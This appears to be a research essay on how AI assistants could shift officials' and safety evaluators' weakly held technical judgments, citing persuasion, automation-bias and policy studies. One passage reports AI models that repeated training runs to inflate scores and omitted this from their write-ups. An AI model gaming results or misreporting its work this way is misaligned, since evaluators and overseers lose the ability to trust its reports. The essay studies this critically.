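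*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that AI's success at persuasion in studies has not carried over to the real world. Low exposure could explain why. But the missing evidence mainly concerns elections and other public contests, where pollsters and campaigns watch opinion closely. If AI had shifted what a few dozen specialists think about reporting deadlines, there might be no survey to show it.

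### When people raise the subject themselves

Most use of AI has little to do with politics. In late September 2026, only about one in 200 American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite. Seeking information and writing are far more common, accounting for 24.4 percent and 23.9 percent of use in an analysis of over 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations that Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*.

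For a technical judgment, exposure is the share of the people making it who use AI to work on it. Suppose 20 people have a say in a reporting deadline and 15 of them research it with the same AI assistant. Exposure is then 75 percent, even if almost nobody else in the country asks an AI about reporting deadlines. If the assistant favours one side, has the same effect as in the social media pilot, and everyone decides that week, the expected shift is 0.75 × 0.17, or about 0.13 standard deviations. This is roughly nine times the estimate for a covert assistant that waits for opportunities to persuade.

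People who use an AI assistant encounter persuasion only if it favours a side, perhaps because its developer told it to or because most of the documents it finds come from one side.

In Zaller's model, people who pay attention to a subject usually know enough to resist unwelcome messages about it. Someone newly assigned a subject at work may pay close attention to it without having that knowledge. An official who uses a chatbot to prepare for a meeting on deadlines would therefore be likely both to receive a message and to accept it, which is less common among ordinary voters.

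Experiments on writing assistants come closer to ordinary use, because the assistant makes suggestions while a person is already writing about the subject. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant, built on the older model GPT-3, that suggested phrases favouring one side. These participants were more likely to argue for that side in their posts, and their answers to a later survey leaned the same way.

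Williams-Ceci and colleagues have since run two experiments with 2,582 people in total, described in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Participants wrote about subjects such as standardised testing and the death penalty. Their attitudes moved toward the assistant's position, and most did not notice that its suggestions were biased. The effect was larger than when people read similar suggestions as ordinary text. One possible reason is that people who accept a suggestion have written an argument for that side themselves, and may come to see it as their own view.

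The researchers chose the subjects and the slant, so their results are weak evidence of how often biased suggestions occur in practice. The experiments do show that an assistant can shift opinions without an open debate. For example, an official drafting a memo on deadlines could accept a dozen suggested phrases about the burden on companies without asking the assistant which deadline is best.

### Opposing messages

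People who hear one side of a question may later hear the other. *Information, Values, and Opinion* (Zaller, 1991) extended the model to two opposing streams of messages, either or both of which can affect a person's opinion. The effect depends partly on which stream is more intense. In a presidential election, a chatbot that favours one candidate competes with advertisements, news reports and friends, and the other side can use AI too.

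The Bayesian example shows that an opposing message can partly reverse a shift in belief. A consultant's report moved the less certain regulator's rating of a model's risk from 30 to about 44. If an equally reliable report then puts the risk at 10, the rating falls to about 37.

A correction can also reverse a shift, as it did in the conspiracy experiment by Costello and colleagues, but someone has to make the correction. On an obscure question, perhaps only one company cares enough to argue its case, and no journalist or campaign group responds.

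Colleagues can raise objections, but they are less likely to if they all use the same assistant. Several officials might each ask it about deadlines, receive similar arguments and find that they agree. They could mistake this agreement for independent confirmation. Agreement makes people harder to persuade, so a later opposing argument might have less effect.

### From opinions to actions

A changed opinion matters mainly if it changes what someone does. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults that measured their support for a real petition and whether they signed it. Talking with the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

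The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Neither is distinguishable from zero. Supplying information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, at 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that combined all the others.

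These correlations compare versions of the AI, so they do not show that the people who changed their minds failed to act. A moderate correlation would also have been hard to detect, because there were so few versions and all eight strategies had fairly similar effects on signing. The AI mainly changed the opinions of people who had not supported the petition, but it increased signing mainly among those who already did, which may help explain the pattern.

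Evidence that AI can change how much people donate is mixed. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants discussed a donation with an AI adviser, another person or nobody. Participants found the AI more convincing than the human adviser, but donations did not differ between the groups. An adviser that helps people think through a choice may affect donations less than a fundraiser that asks for money.

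AI can also change how people act on a belief without changing the belief itself. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) studied about 4,000 Americans, giving some of them information on past inflation, a conversation with an AI about inflation and their finances, or both. The AI generally advised people to cut their spending. The conversations changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but left their uncertainty and their understanding of economic concepts largely the same. An AI could similarly change which reporting deadline an official thinks a model's risk calls for without changing the official's estimate of that risk.

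Voters can hold an opinion for years without acting on it. Zaller notes evidence that party supporters adopt their leaders' positions on major issues but give those positions little weight when they vote. An official who drafts rules can act on an opinion much sooner, simply by writing "15 days" into a draft. Whether that figure becomes law depends on how many other people review the draft and how firmly they hold their own views.

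## Technical judgments made by experts and AI overseers

Officials who write rules for AI often rely on estimates from experts, such as an evaluator who tests whether a new model could help someone build a weapon. An AI that shifted the evaluator's estimate could influence a rule even if the official never used the AI. How easily it could do this depends partly on how firmly experts hold such estimates. The evidence on this is mixed, and experts seem to hold their broad views on AI risk more firmly than their answers to narrow questions.

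### Forecasts that change with the question

AI researchers' forecasts vary greatly with the wording of the question. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two machine-learning conferences (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). They asked some for the year by which an event would reach a given probability, and others for the probability that it would happen within a given number of years. These are two ways of asking about the same belief, so a researcher who thinks an event has a 50 percent chance of happening by 2050 should answer "2050" when asked for the year and "50 percent" when asked about 2050. But the wording affected the answers to every forecasting question in the survey.

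The researchers' forecasts also depended on whether a question mentioned tasks or jobs. They gave a 50 percent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within about 45 years. When the question was about every job, they gave the same chance within about 120 years, although *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) describes the two questions as logically equivalent. Researchers with settled forecasts would be unlikely to give answers 75 years apart to nearly the same question.

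*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) compares forecasts that a group of researchers made in 2016 and again in 2019. Forecasts of when AI would outperform people at every task changed by more than chance would easily explain among the 22 researchers who gave probabilities, but showed no detectable change among the 27 who gave years. Whether these researchers had changed their minds therefore seemed to depend on how the question was worded, though both groups were small.

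Later surveys have kept varying the wording of their questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) explains that framing seems more likely to affect answers to complex questions. Comparisons may vary less with wording than the numbers themselves. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), AI researchers guessed what other people expected about subjective experience in AI, and with both wordings they guessed on average that the public expected it sooner than AI researchers did.

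These surveys are only indirect evidence about overseers. Most of the questions are about distant events that few researchers estimate as part of their job, and an evaluator who has tested a model for three weeks may have a much steadier opinion of that model.

### Disagreement among safety researchers

Judging research on AI safety is closer to what overseers do. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced safety researchers to score AI-written research proposals from 1 to 5. When one researcher preferred one proposal to another, others who had scored both agreed only 53 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

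The ten researchers in the study then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Discussion alone did not help, since agreement with researchers outside the pair was 49 percent across all revised scores. Agreement was 68 percent for revised judgments in which a researcher reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues built their final test from 92 confident judgments in which the two scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that other researchers would agree with 77 percent of these judgments.

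The researchers' recorded discussions contain reasons for the disagreements:

| Reason | Share of disagreements |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise | 23% |
| Different priorities among importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
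| Unclear how far the proposal had to answer the question behind it | 5% |
| Other reasons | 19% |

Experts who often disagree may still hold their views strongly. Two researchers may disagree about whether a technique will generalise because each has spent years on experiments that support a different answer. But about a quarter of the disagreements come from misreadings or from not knowing about earlier work, and in those cases a judgment ought to change as soon as someone points out the problem. An AI assistant could do that, but it could also persuade a researcher by citing earlier work that is less relevant than it sounds.

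### Experts who barely moved

Many AI experts know little about the arguments for AI risk. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 of them, mostly academic researchers. Field asked about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as avoiding being switched off. Only 21 percent knew the concept well or fairly well, while 63 percent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Even so, 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

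By the knowledge indicator, many of these experts hold their views on AI risk weakly. Their views also varied with their knowledge. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 percent agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Learning about the subject may have changed people's minds, or people who were already worried may have read more about it.

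Field also tested whether reading would change the experts' views. Each expert read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings about advanced technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. The experts' agreement with statements about AI risk hardly changed, whichever text they read. Field suggests that the experts have coherent worldviews that resist new arguments.

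The experiment was too small to settle this. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 per text. If the changes in individual answers had a standard deviation of 0.7 points on the five-point scale, the margin of error for comparing a warning with the magazine article would be about 0.4 points. The single open conversation about universal basic income moved people by about half a point, so Field could have missed an effect nearly as large. The experts also could not raise objections and get a reply, as they could with a chatbot.

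Longer debates have not shifted views much either. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, ran a tournament in which subject experts and skilled general forecasters debated threats to humanity for months. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median forecaster gave 0.38 percent. The institute later ran an adversarial collaboration, in which 22 people who disagreed about AI risk worked together to find the source of their disagreement, but neither side moved much toward the other.

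People in these debates had often argued about AI risk for years, and many were known for their position, so their views resemble the official's belief in human control. An evaluator has no such history with an estimate for a model that came out last week, and could hold it as weakly as the official believes in a 72-hour deadline, even if the evaluator's general view of AI risk is very firm.

### Weight of advice

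As a formula, the weight of advice is:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose an evaluator puts the chance that a model has a dangerous capability at 10 percent. After reading an AI-written analysis of the test results that gives a 2 percent chance, the evaluator lowers the estimate to 5 percent. The weight of advice is (5 − 10) / (2 − 10), or 0.625. If the company's rules require further tests whenever the estimate is above 6 percent, the company no longer has to run them.

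A weight of 0.5 would have been enough to bring the estimate down to 6 percent. When a decision depends on a threshold, a small difference in weight can change the decision or have no effect on it. If the evaluator had started at 20 percent, the same weight of 0.625 would have led to a final estimate of about 9 percent, and the tests would have gone ahead.

The weight also depends on the scale. For small probabilities, researchers often use the logarithm of the odds, where the step from 2 to 5 percent is larger than the step from 5 to 10 percent. On that scale, the evaluator moved only 44 percent of the way to the advice. The weight is also unstable when the advice is close to the initial estimate. If the advice were 9 percent and the evaluator went from 10 to 8 percent, the weight would be 2. Researchers therefore often leave out such cases and limit the weight to between 0 and 1.

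*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) applied both of these rules in an experiment where 69 people made forecasts and then saw advice. On average, they gave a weight of 0.41 to advice from a personal AI and 0.44 to advice from a human expert. With a weight of 0.41, the evaluator would have ended at 6.7 percent and the further tests would have happened.

When participants saw recommendations from both a personal AI and a company's AI, they gave their own initial estimate a weight of only 0.35 in their final forecasts. If the evaluator applied the same weights after reading two AI analyses that both estimated 2 percent, the final estimate would be 4.8 percent. Two analyses would deserve this much influence if they were independent, but two AI models may make the same mistake.

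A high weight of advice is not in itself a mistake. In the Bayesian model, the right weight is 0.5 if the evaluator and the AI are equally reliable and make independent errors. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reviews research that found people usually stick too closely to their initial estimates. To tell whether the shift improved the evaluator's judgment or made it worse, someone would have to know whether the model had the capability.

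### Helpful and harmful shifts in medicine

Medical trials can separate helpful shifts from harmful ones because the researchers know the right answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians working in dermatology to answer 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with its cited sources and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

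When the physicians were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 64.3 percent of the time. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 64.6 percent of the time. They kept their right answer far less often when they thought at least one source supported the AI's wrong answer (8 of 23 cases) than when they thought none did (23 of 25).

The sources may not have caused all of this difference, because physicians who already found the AI's answer plausible may have been quicker to judge that a source supported it. The number of cases is also small. But the result fits the conversational experiments' findings on information density, since in both settings people changed their minds more when the AI supplied what looked like evidence.

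The balance between mistakes corrected and mistakes introduced was less favourable in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists that closely resembles the evaluator's situation. The pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, and the researchers classed each estimate as above or below 25 percent. In 67 of 560 assessments, a pathologist crossed this threshold to agree with the AI. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 introduced one. Time pressure did not make harmful changes more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

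In other trials harmful shifts were rare, perhaps more because the AI was accurate than because the doctors resisted its errors. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that accuracy fell after AI assistance in only 0.6 percent of observations. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, so the pathologists had few opportunities to be misled. In 12 observations, about a tenth of the model's errors, they adopted a wrong prediction in a way that met the study's strict definition of harm. If the model had been less accurate, the same readiness to follow it would have done more harm.

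Physicians can also pay too little attention to AI. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4 for written cases. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, those with access scored 76 percent and those without scored 74, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access. If diagnoses were weakly held in general, the physicians with GPT-4 should have moved closer to its score.

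### Training, experience and confidence

Bad advice from AI still misled doctors who had been trained to use it in a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They worked on six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, but for half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases.

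The physicians with flawed recommendations scored 14.0 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning, with a margin of error from 8.3 to 19.7. If the errors had no effect on the three unaltered cases, the drop on the three flawed ones would be about 28 points. Using the advice was optional, and about 70 percent of participants in each group chose to, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. All the physicians in the trial could consult AI and had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice, or whether the course reduced the harm.

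*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a breast-cancer screening study by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience partly protected radiologists from wrong suggestions. The 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
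|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were right, so experience helped only when the suggestions were wrong. This matches the Bayesian account of expertise. But when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* similarly reports that junior doctors and doctors working outside their speciality agree with wrong AI output more often. This is a concern for AI evaluation, where an evaluator may be an expert in machine learning but new to biology.

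Explanations sometimes help experts notice mistakes. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. Those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked without AI. A diagnosis alone, or a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, gave no clear benefit.

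When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists who saw the ranked list gave the same wrong diagnosis in 80 percent of cases, compared with about 30 percent for the other two formats. The comparison is not entirely fair, because GPT-4 made its mistakes on different cases in each format, and some radiologists would have made the same mistake alone. GPT-4 was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained after one adjustment for this difference in accuracy, but disappeared among cases where GPT-4 was equally accurate in every format. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes another randomised study, in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

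There is less evidence on whether confidence protects experts. Before the safety researchers in *TASTE* discussed the proposals, other researchers agreed with even their most confident preferences only 59 percent of the time. Confidence was therefore a poor predictor of agreement, at least before discussion. A confident evaluator might resist an AI's wrong analysis but might just as easily resist a correct one.

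### Reviewers at an AI conference

In the large trial closest to AI evaluation, AI researchers judged each other's work. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, which took place at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main AI conferences. Reviewers there score each paper from 1 to 10 and explain their scores. A system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 read about half of the 44,831 reviews shortly after reviewers submitted them. Where it found problems, it suggested improvements that only the reviewer and the organisers could see.

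| Outcome | With AI feedback | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who updated their review | 26.6% | 9.4% |
| Reviewers who changed a score during the review period | 8.1% | 7.5% |
| Reviewers who changed a score after the authors replied | 31.7% | 30.6% |
| Papers accepted | 32.3% | 30.8% |

Many reviewers revised their reviews, and the revisions seem to have helped. Two AI researchers compared 100 reviews before and after revision, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89 percent of the time. But average scores changed no more than in the control group, and the difference in acceptance rates could easily be due to chance.

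This is only weak evidence that reviewers' verdicts resist AI influence, because the AI never argued for a verdict. The researchers designed it to ask for more specific comments, point to passages a reviewer might have missed, and flag unprofessional remarks. They did not show it the reviewer's scores. Many reviewers read the feedback and took it seriously, since 26.6 percent revised their text. A system that told reviewers a paper deserved an 8 might have had a much larger effect on the scores.

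### AI-written analysis of AI research

An evaluator may read an AI's summary of an experiment instead of the full records, which can run to thousands of pages. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) shows how such a summary can mislead. The research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing time on the specialised chips used to train AI. The models had to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published but neither model had seen.

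GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5's technique did not improve performance, but both models implied success in their write-ups. When they struggled to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave random variation more chances to produce a good score. Their working notes show that both recognised this would inflate the results. In the write-ups, Fable 5 mentioned the repeated runs only in passing and only for some measures, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not mention them.

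Suppose a technique has no effect, and its score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of ten runs will be about 3 points above the true score on average, and a reader who sees only that run will think the technique works. Similarly, an evaluator who sees only the most reassuring result from ten tests for a dangerous capability will underestimate the risk.

The write-ups also described the models' techniques in detail but barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye say that the write-ups contained nothing directly untrue but left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known, or both. This is close to what Costello and colleagues called paltering, though here the researchers had not told the models to persuade anyone. Epoch AI's staff discovered the problem because they checked each result themselves. Owen and Bye do not report how readers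 with only the write-ups would have judged the techniques.

Checking may become harder as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) work at METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, they conclude that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. When a test no longer gives a clear answer, the evaluator has to rely more on judgment. According to the medical research in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more readily to an AI's output the harder it is to verify.

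AI advice can also be poor on questions where experts are unsure. The best model in the *TASTE* study, Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the confident researchers 60 percent of the time, and all the other models did about as well as chance. Reversing the order of the two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. A safety researcher who gave such a model's opinion a weight of 0.4 would often be shifting their own judgment toward a nearly random answer.

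None of the trials above tested people whose job is to assess AI models, so applying their results to such people requires some guesswork. Evaluators often have more time than a doctor in an experiment, and colleagues who review their work. But doctors usually learn eventually whether a diagnosis was right, while an evaluator who estimates a probability of 5 percent may never find out whether 10 percent would have been better. Evaluators therefore have less chance to learn when to trust an AI's analysis.

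To test this directly, researchers could give evaluators the same records from a real model and ask them to estimate the risk and rate their confidence. Half would then read an AI analysis arguing for a lower risk, and half would read one arguing for a higher risk, with the same number of claims and sources in each. If the model's capabilities were already known from other evidence, the researchers could count how many evaluators moved toward the truth and how many away from it.

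## Policy judgments made by regulators and legislators

An evaluator's estimate of a model's risk affects the public mainly through the rules that depend on it, and the officials who write those rules have to settle many small details. They probably hold their broad aims firmly. A legislator may have campaigned on making technology companies accountable, voted for it several times and heard party colleagues argue for it, but spent only ten minutes on whether a company should report an incident within three days or fifteen.

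Repeated votes and clear party positions may help keep political views steady. Deadlines, definitions, thresholds and audit intervals seldom get repeated votes or clear party positions, because a legislature may vote only once on a bill that contains dozens of them.

### The details of three state laws

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 all require companies that build the most advanced AI models to disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws amount to a national standard, because developers will operate their models in those states and everywhere else. A number that a few people choose in one state capital can therefore affect the whole country.

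The laws differ most visibly on deadlines. New York requires developers to disclose an incident within 72 hours, as Pozza, Scott and White explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. California allows 15 days, but only 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the text of the law on the legal site Counsel Stack. A longer deadline is likely to make the report more accurate about the cause, but it delays any warning the regulator can give other companies, and one of them could have the same accident in the meantime.

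California's 24-hour rule weakens the case for a short deadline, because it already covers the most urgent incidents. An official who favours a 72-hour deadline without knowing about that rule might reasonably change their mind after learning of it, so a new fact can improve a weakly held judgment as well as worsen it.

When a reporting period starts can matter as much as how long it lasts. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces a memo in which New York's governor wrote that the 72 hours would run from the company's determination that a critical safety incident had occurred. California's 15 days run from the discovery of the incident. Suppose engineers notice on 1 March that a model is sending files to an unknown server, and the company concludes on 14 March that this was a critical safety incident. On the governor's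 description, New York's deadline is 17 March. California's deadline is 16 March if the period starts when the engineers noticed the problem, or 29 March if it starts when the company reached its conclusion. An official could feel strongly about the 72-hour limit but have no view on when it starts.

Legislators also had to decide which companies to cover. The RAISE Act originally applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. An amendment replaced computing power with revenue in the definition of a large developer, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A start-up that spent $300 million training a model but had no revenue could have counted as a large developer under the old definition, but would not under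 the new one.

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that Illinois will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to have an independent audit every year from 2028. If a company stops following its own safety rules at a random moment, the next annual audit is six months away on average, compared with a year if audits took place every two years. The table lists these choices with one alternative for each.

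| Detail | Current law | Possible alternative | Effect of the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting deadline | 15 days (California) | 72 hours | Earlier warning, less known about the cause |
| Start of the clock | Determination that an incident occurred (New York governor's memo) | First sign of a problem | Companies cannot gain time by investigating slowly |
| Companies covered | Revenue above $500 million (Illinois audits) | Computing power used in training | Includes start-ups with large models and few sales |
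| Audit interval | One year (Illinois) | Two years | Lower cost, but lapses last longer before an audit |

Definitions can also include numerical thresholds. An analysis from the California State Assembly describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Most people would agree that a law on catastrophic risk needs a threshold, but few could say why it should be 50 deaths rather than 20 or 100.

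### Changes in a bill and changes of mind

Early versions of the New York and California bills required independent audits, but the final laws do not. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the California draft delayed its annual audits to give the new auditing industry time to grow. MultiState reports that negotiators in New York removed the audits and reduced the fines but kept the 72-hour deadline.

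Legislators did not necessarily hold their views on audits weakly, since a legislator may give up a provision they firmly believe in to get the governor's signature. The 72-hour rule may have survived because its supporters defended it or because its opponents cared more about fines. To measure how firmly legislators held these views, a researcher would have to ask them about each provision in private, present a good argument against it and ask again.

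Legislators' views on AI may become firmer if the parties take sides. *How New Issues Become Polarized* draws on a survey of 129 state legislators and on legislative debates in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. AI policymaking in the United States appeared bipartisan at first, but later developments raised the question of whether it would become more polarised. A party position on whether states should regulate AI would give legislators a reason to resist arguments on that question, but would help them less in choosing deadlines. A legislator who knows that their party wants strict rules can infer that a 3-day deadline is better than a 15-day one, but not whether it is better than a 5-day one.

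### Why obscure questions favour people with information

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied who wins when the public is not paying attention, mainly by looking at the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Managers usually got the rules they wanted. Voters did not care about takeover rules, so politicians had little reason to learn about them and, like journalists, deferred to managers, who knew the subject well. Managers had much less success on executive pay once it angered the public.

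The political scientist Nolan McCarty argues that a regulator can predict a rule's effects on a complicated industry only with detailed knowledge of that industry, and that most people with that knowledge work for the companies the rule would cover. The regulator may then favour the companies without bribery or bad faith, because their account of the facts is the only detailed one available. *Agenda Influence Under Information Asymmetry (2026)* argues that Congress's similar dependence on government agencies varies with the capacity of congressional staff and the maturity of the policy area.

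In the Bayesian model, the first report on an unfamiliar subject has the largest effect. On an obscure question, whoever has a reason to write a report can decide what goes into it. The official from the earlier examples may have attended only one briefing on reporting deadlines, so it matters who gave it.

Conversational AI could make officials less dependent on lobbyists. An official could ask an assistant how airlines or hospitals report accidents instead of relying on a lobbyist's description. But many assistants are made by companies that the rules would cover, so the official may still be relying on a company with a stake in those rules.

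Public attention to regulation is very uneven. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collects 42.3 million public comments that 44 American federal agencies received between 2016 and 2026. The Federal Communications Commission received 30.6 million, while the agency responsible for mine safety received 869. About 25 million of the Commission's comments came in one 2017 proceeding on internet regulation, many of them from organised campaigns. By Culpepper's argument, mining companies should have more influence over the details of mine safety rules than internet providers had over the 2017 rule, although comment counts are only a rough measure of salience.

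Whether federal law should override state AI laws had become a national debate by the end of 2025, but voters who care about AI do not necessarily care about when a reporting deadline starts to run. The influence of information suppliers depends on how much voters care about each provision, which a poll on how much people worry about AI would not measure.

New York's recent AI laws also include rules for chatbots and for synthetic media, such as AI-generated images. Voters encounter both themselves, so these rules are more likely than a revenue threshold to become a public issue. But if a company waited two weeks to report a serious accident, the reporting deadline might become front-page news, and legislators would soon take firm public positions on it.

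### Experiments with officials

*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports an experiment on what gets legislators' attention. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with a think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States. Some received a story about AI, such as the wrongful arrest of a man after a facial recognition error. Others received expert information, and a control group received only basic information about the think tank. Each email also invited the legislator to a webinar.

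Legislators who received a story were 30 percent more likely to engage with the email than those in the control group, and expert information increased engagement by about as much. Engagement meant clicking on a link, registering for the webinar, or attending it. In Zaller's terms, the experiment measured reception but not acceptance. It also gives no direct evidence about how strongly legislators held their views.

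Legislators in states without AI laws engaged more with the emails, which fits with their views being unsettled, though they may just have needed the information more. Legislatures with more staff and resources also engaged more. Officials who most lack information may therefore be harder to reach by email, but an AI assistant already on their computer would not have this problem.

*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) comes closest to measuring how strongly officials hold technical judgments. It surveyed 400 people, mostly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices. About a fifth were policymakers, such as programme officers in government agencies, and the rest were researchers or staff of aid organisations. Participants estimated how much school enrolment would rise if families received cash payments or pupils received free school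 meals. They first gave a single best guess, then spread probability over a range of possible effects. A wider spread meant less certainty. They then saw invented results from two studies and estimated the effect again.

Policymakers began more certain than researchers but knew the programmes less well, like the official who was very certain about reporting deadlines but scored low on the quiz about them. People who were more certain generally changed their estimates less, as the Bayesian model predicts, and so did people who knew the research well. But the policymakers moved toward the new results about as far as online workers with no special knowledge, while researchers and aid staff moved less in some analyses.

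These comparisons are imprecise because they include only about 84 policymakers, but they suggest that certainty protects officials from persuasion less than one might expect when little knowledge supports it. All the groups paid too little attention to how precise the results were. In a simulation based on their answers, a typical participant who read six studies ended up with a 95 percent range 31 percent narrower than the evidence justified. An official who read several AI summaries of weak studies could similarly become too sure of the conclusion.

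*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with local governments in Brazil, one on beliefs and one on decisions. In the first, 764 officials, most of them mayors, estimated how much an early childhood programme would improve children's test scores in their town. They then learned the result of a real study and could revise their estimate. On average, they gave the study a weight of about one third. When they saw a second study, they gave it less weight than the first, as the Bayesian model predicts for people whose uncertainty has fallen.

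Officials varied widely around this average, and 28 percent did not change their estimate at all. They may have held firm views, but the researchers did not measure certainty. Some may have changed their minds too slightly to register, because participants could answer only in steps of 0.1 standard deviations, and others may not have been paying attention. Nearly all the participants were willing to give up something of value to learn a study's result, which would be odd if a quarter of them had already made up their minds.

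In the second experiment, the researchers invited a random half of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session on reminder letters to taxpayers. About 38 percent of those invited attended. Between 15 and 24 months later, 32 percent of towns in the control group used the letters, and attending the session had raised the chance that a town used them by 10 percentage points. Averaged across all invited mayors, including those who did not attend, the increase was about 4 points.

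The effect lasted much longer than most opinion changes in AI experiments, perhaps because a town that has started sending letters has little reason to stop. The letters were cheap and uncontroversial, so the result is most relevant to decisions that nobody strongly opposes. An official might have no strong objection to a reporting deadline, but the companies that have to meet it probably would.

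None of these experiments used AI. The public administration researchers Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested whether people defer more to an algorithm than to a human expert. Participants in the Netherlands saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. They did not follow the prediction more often when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. A later study with 1,345 civil servants had the same result.

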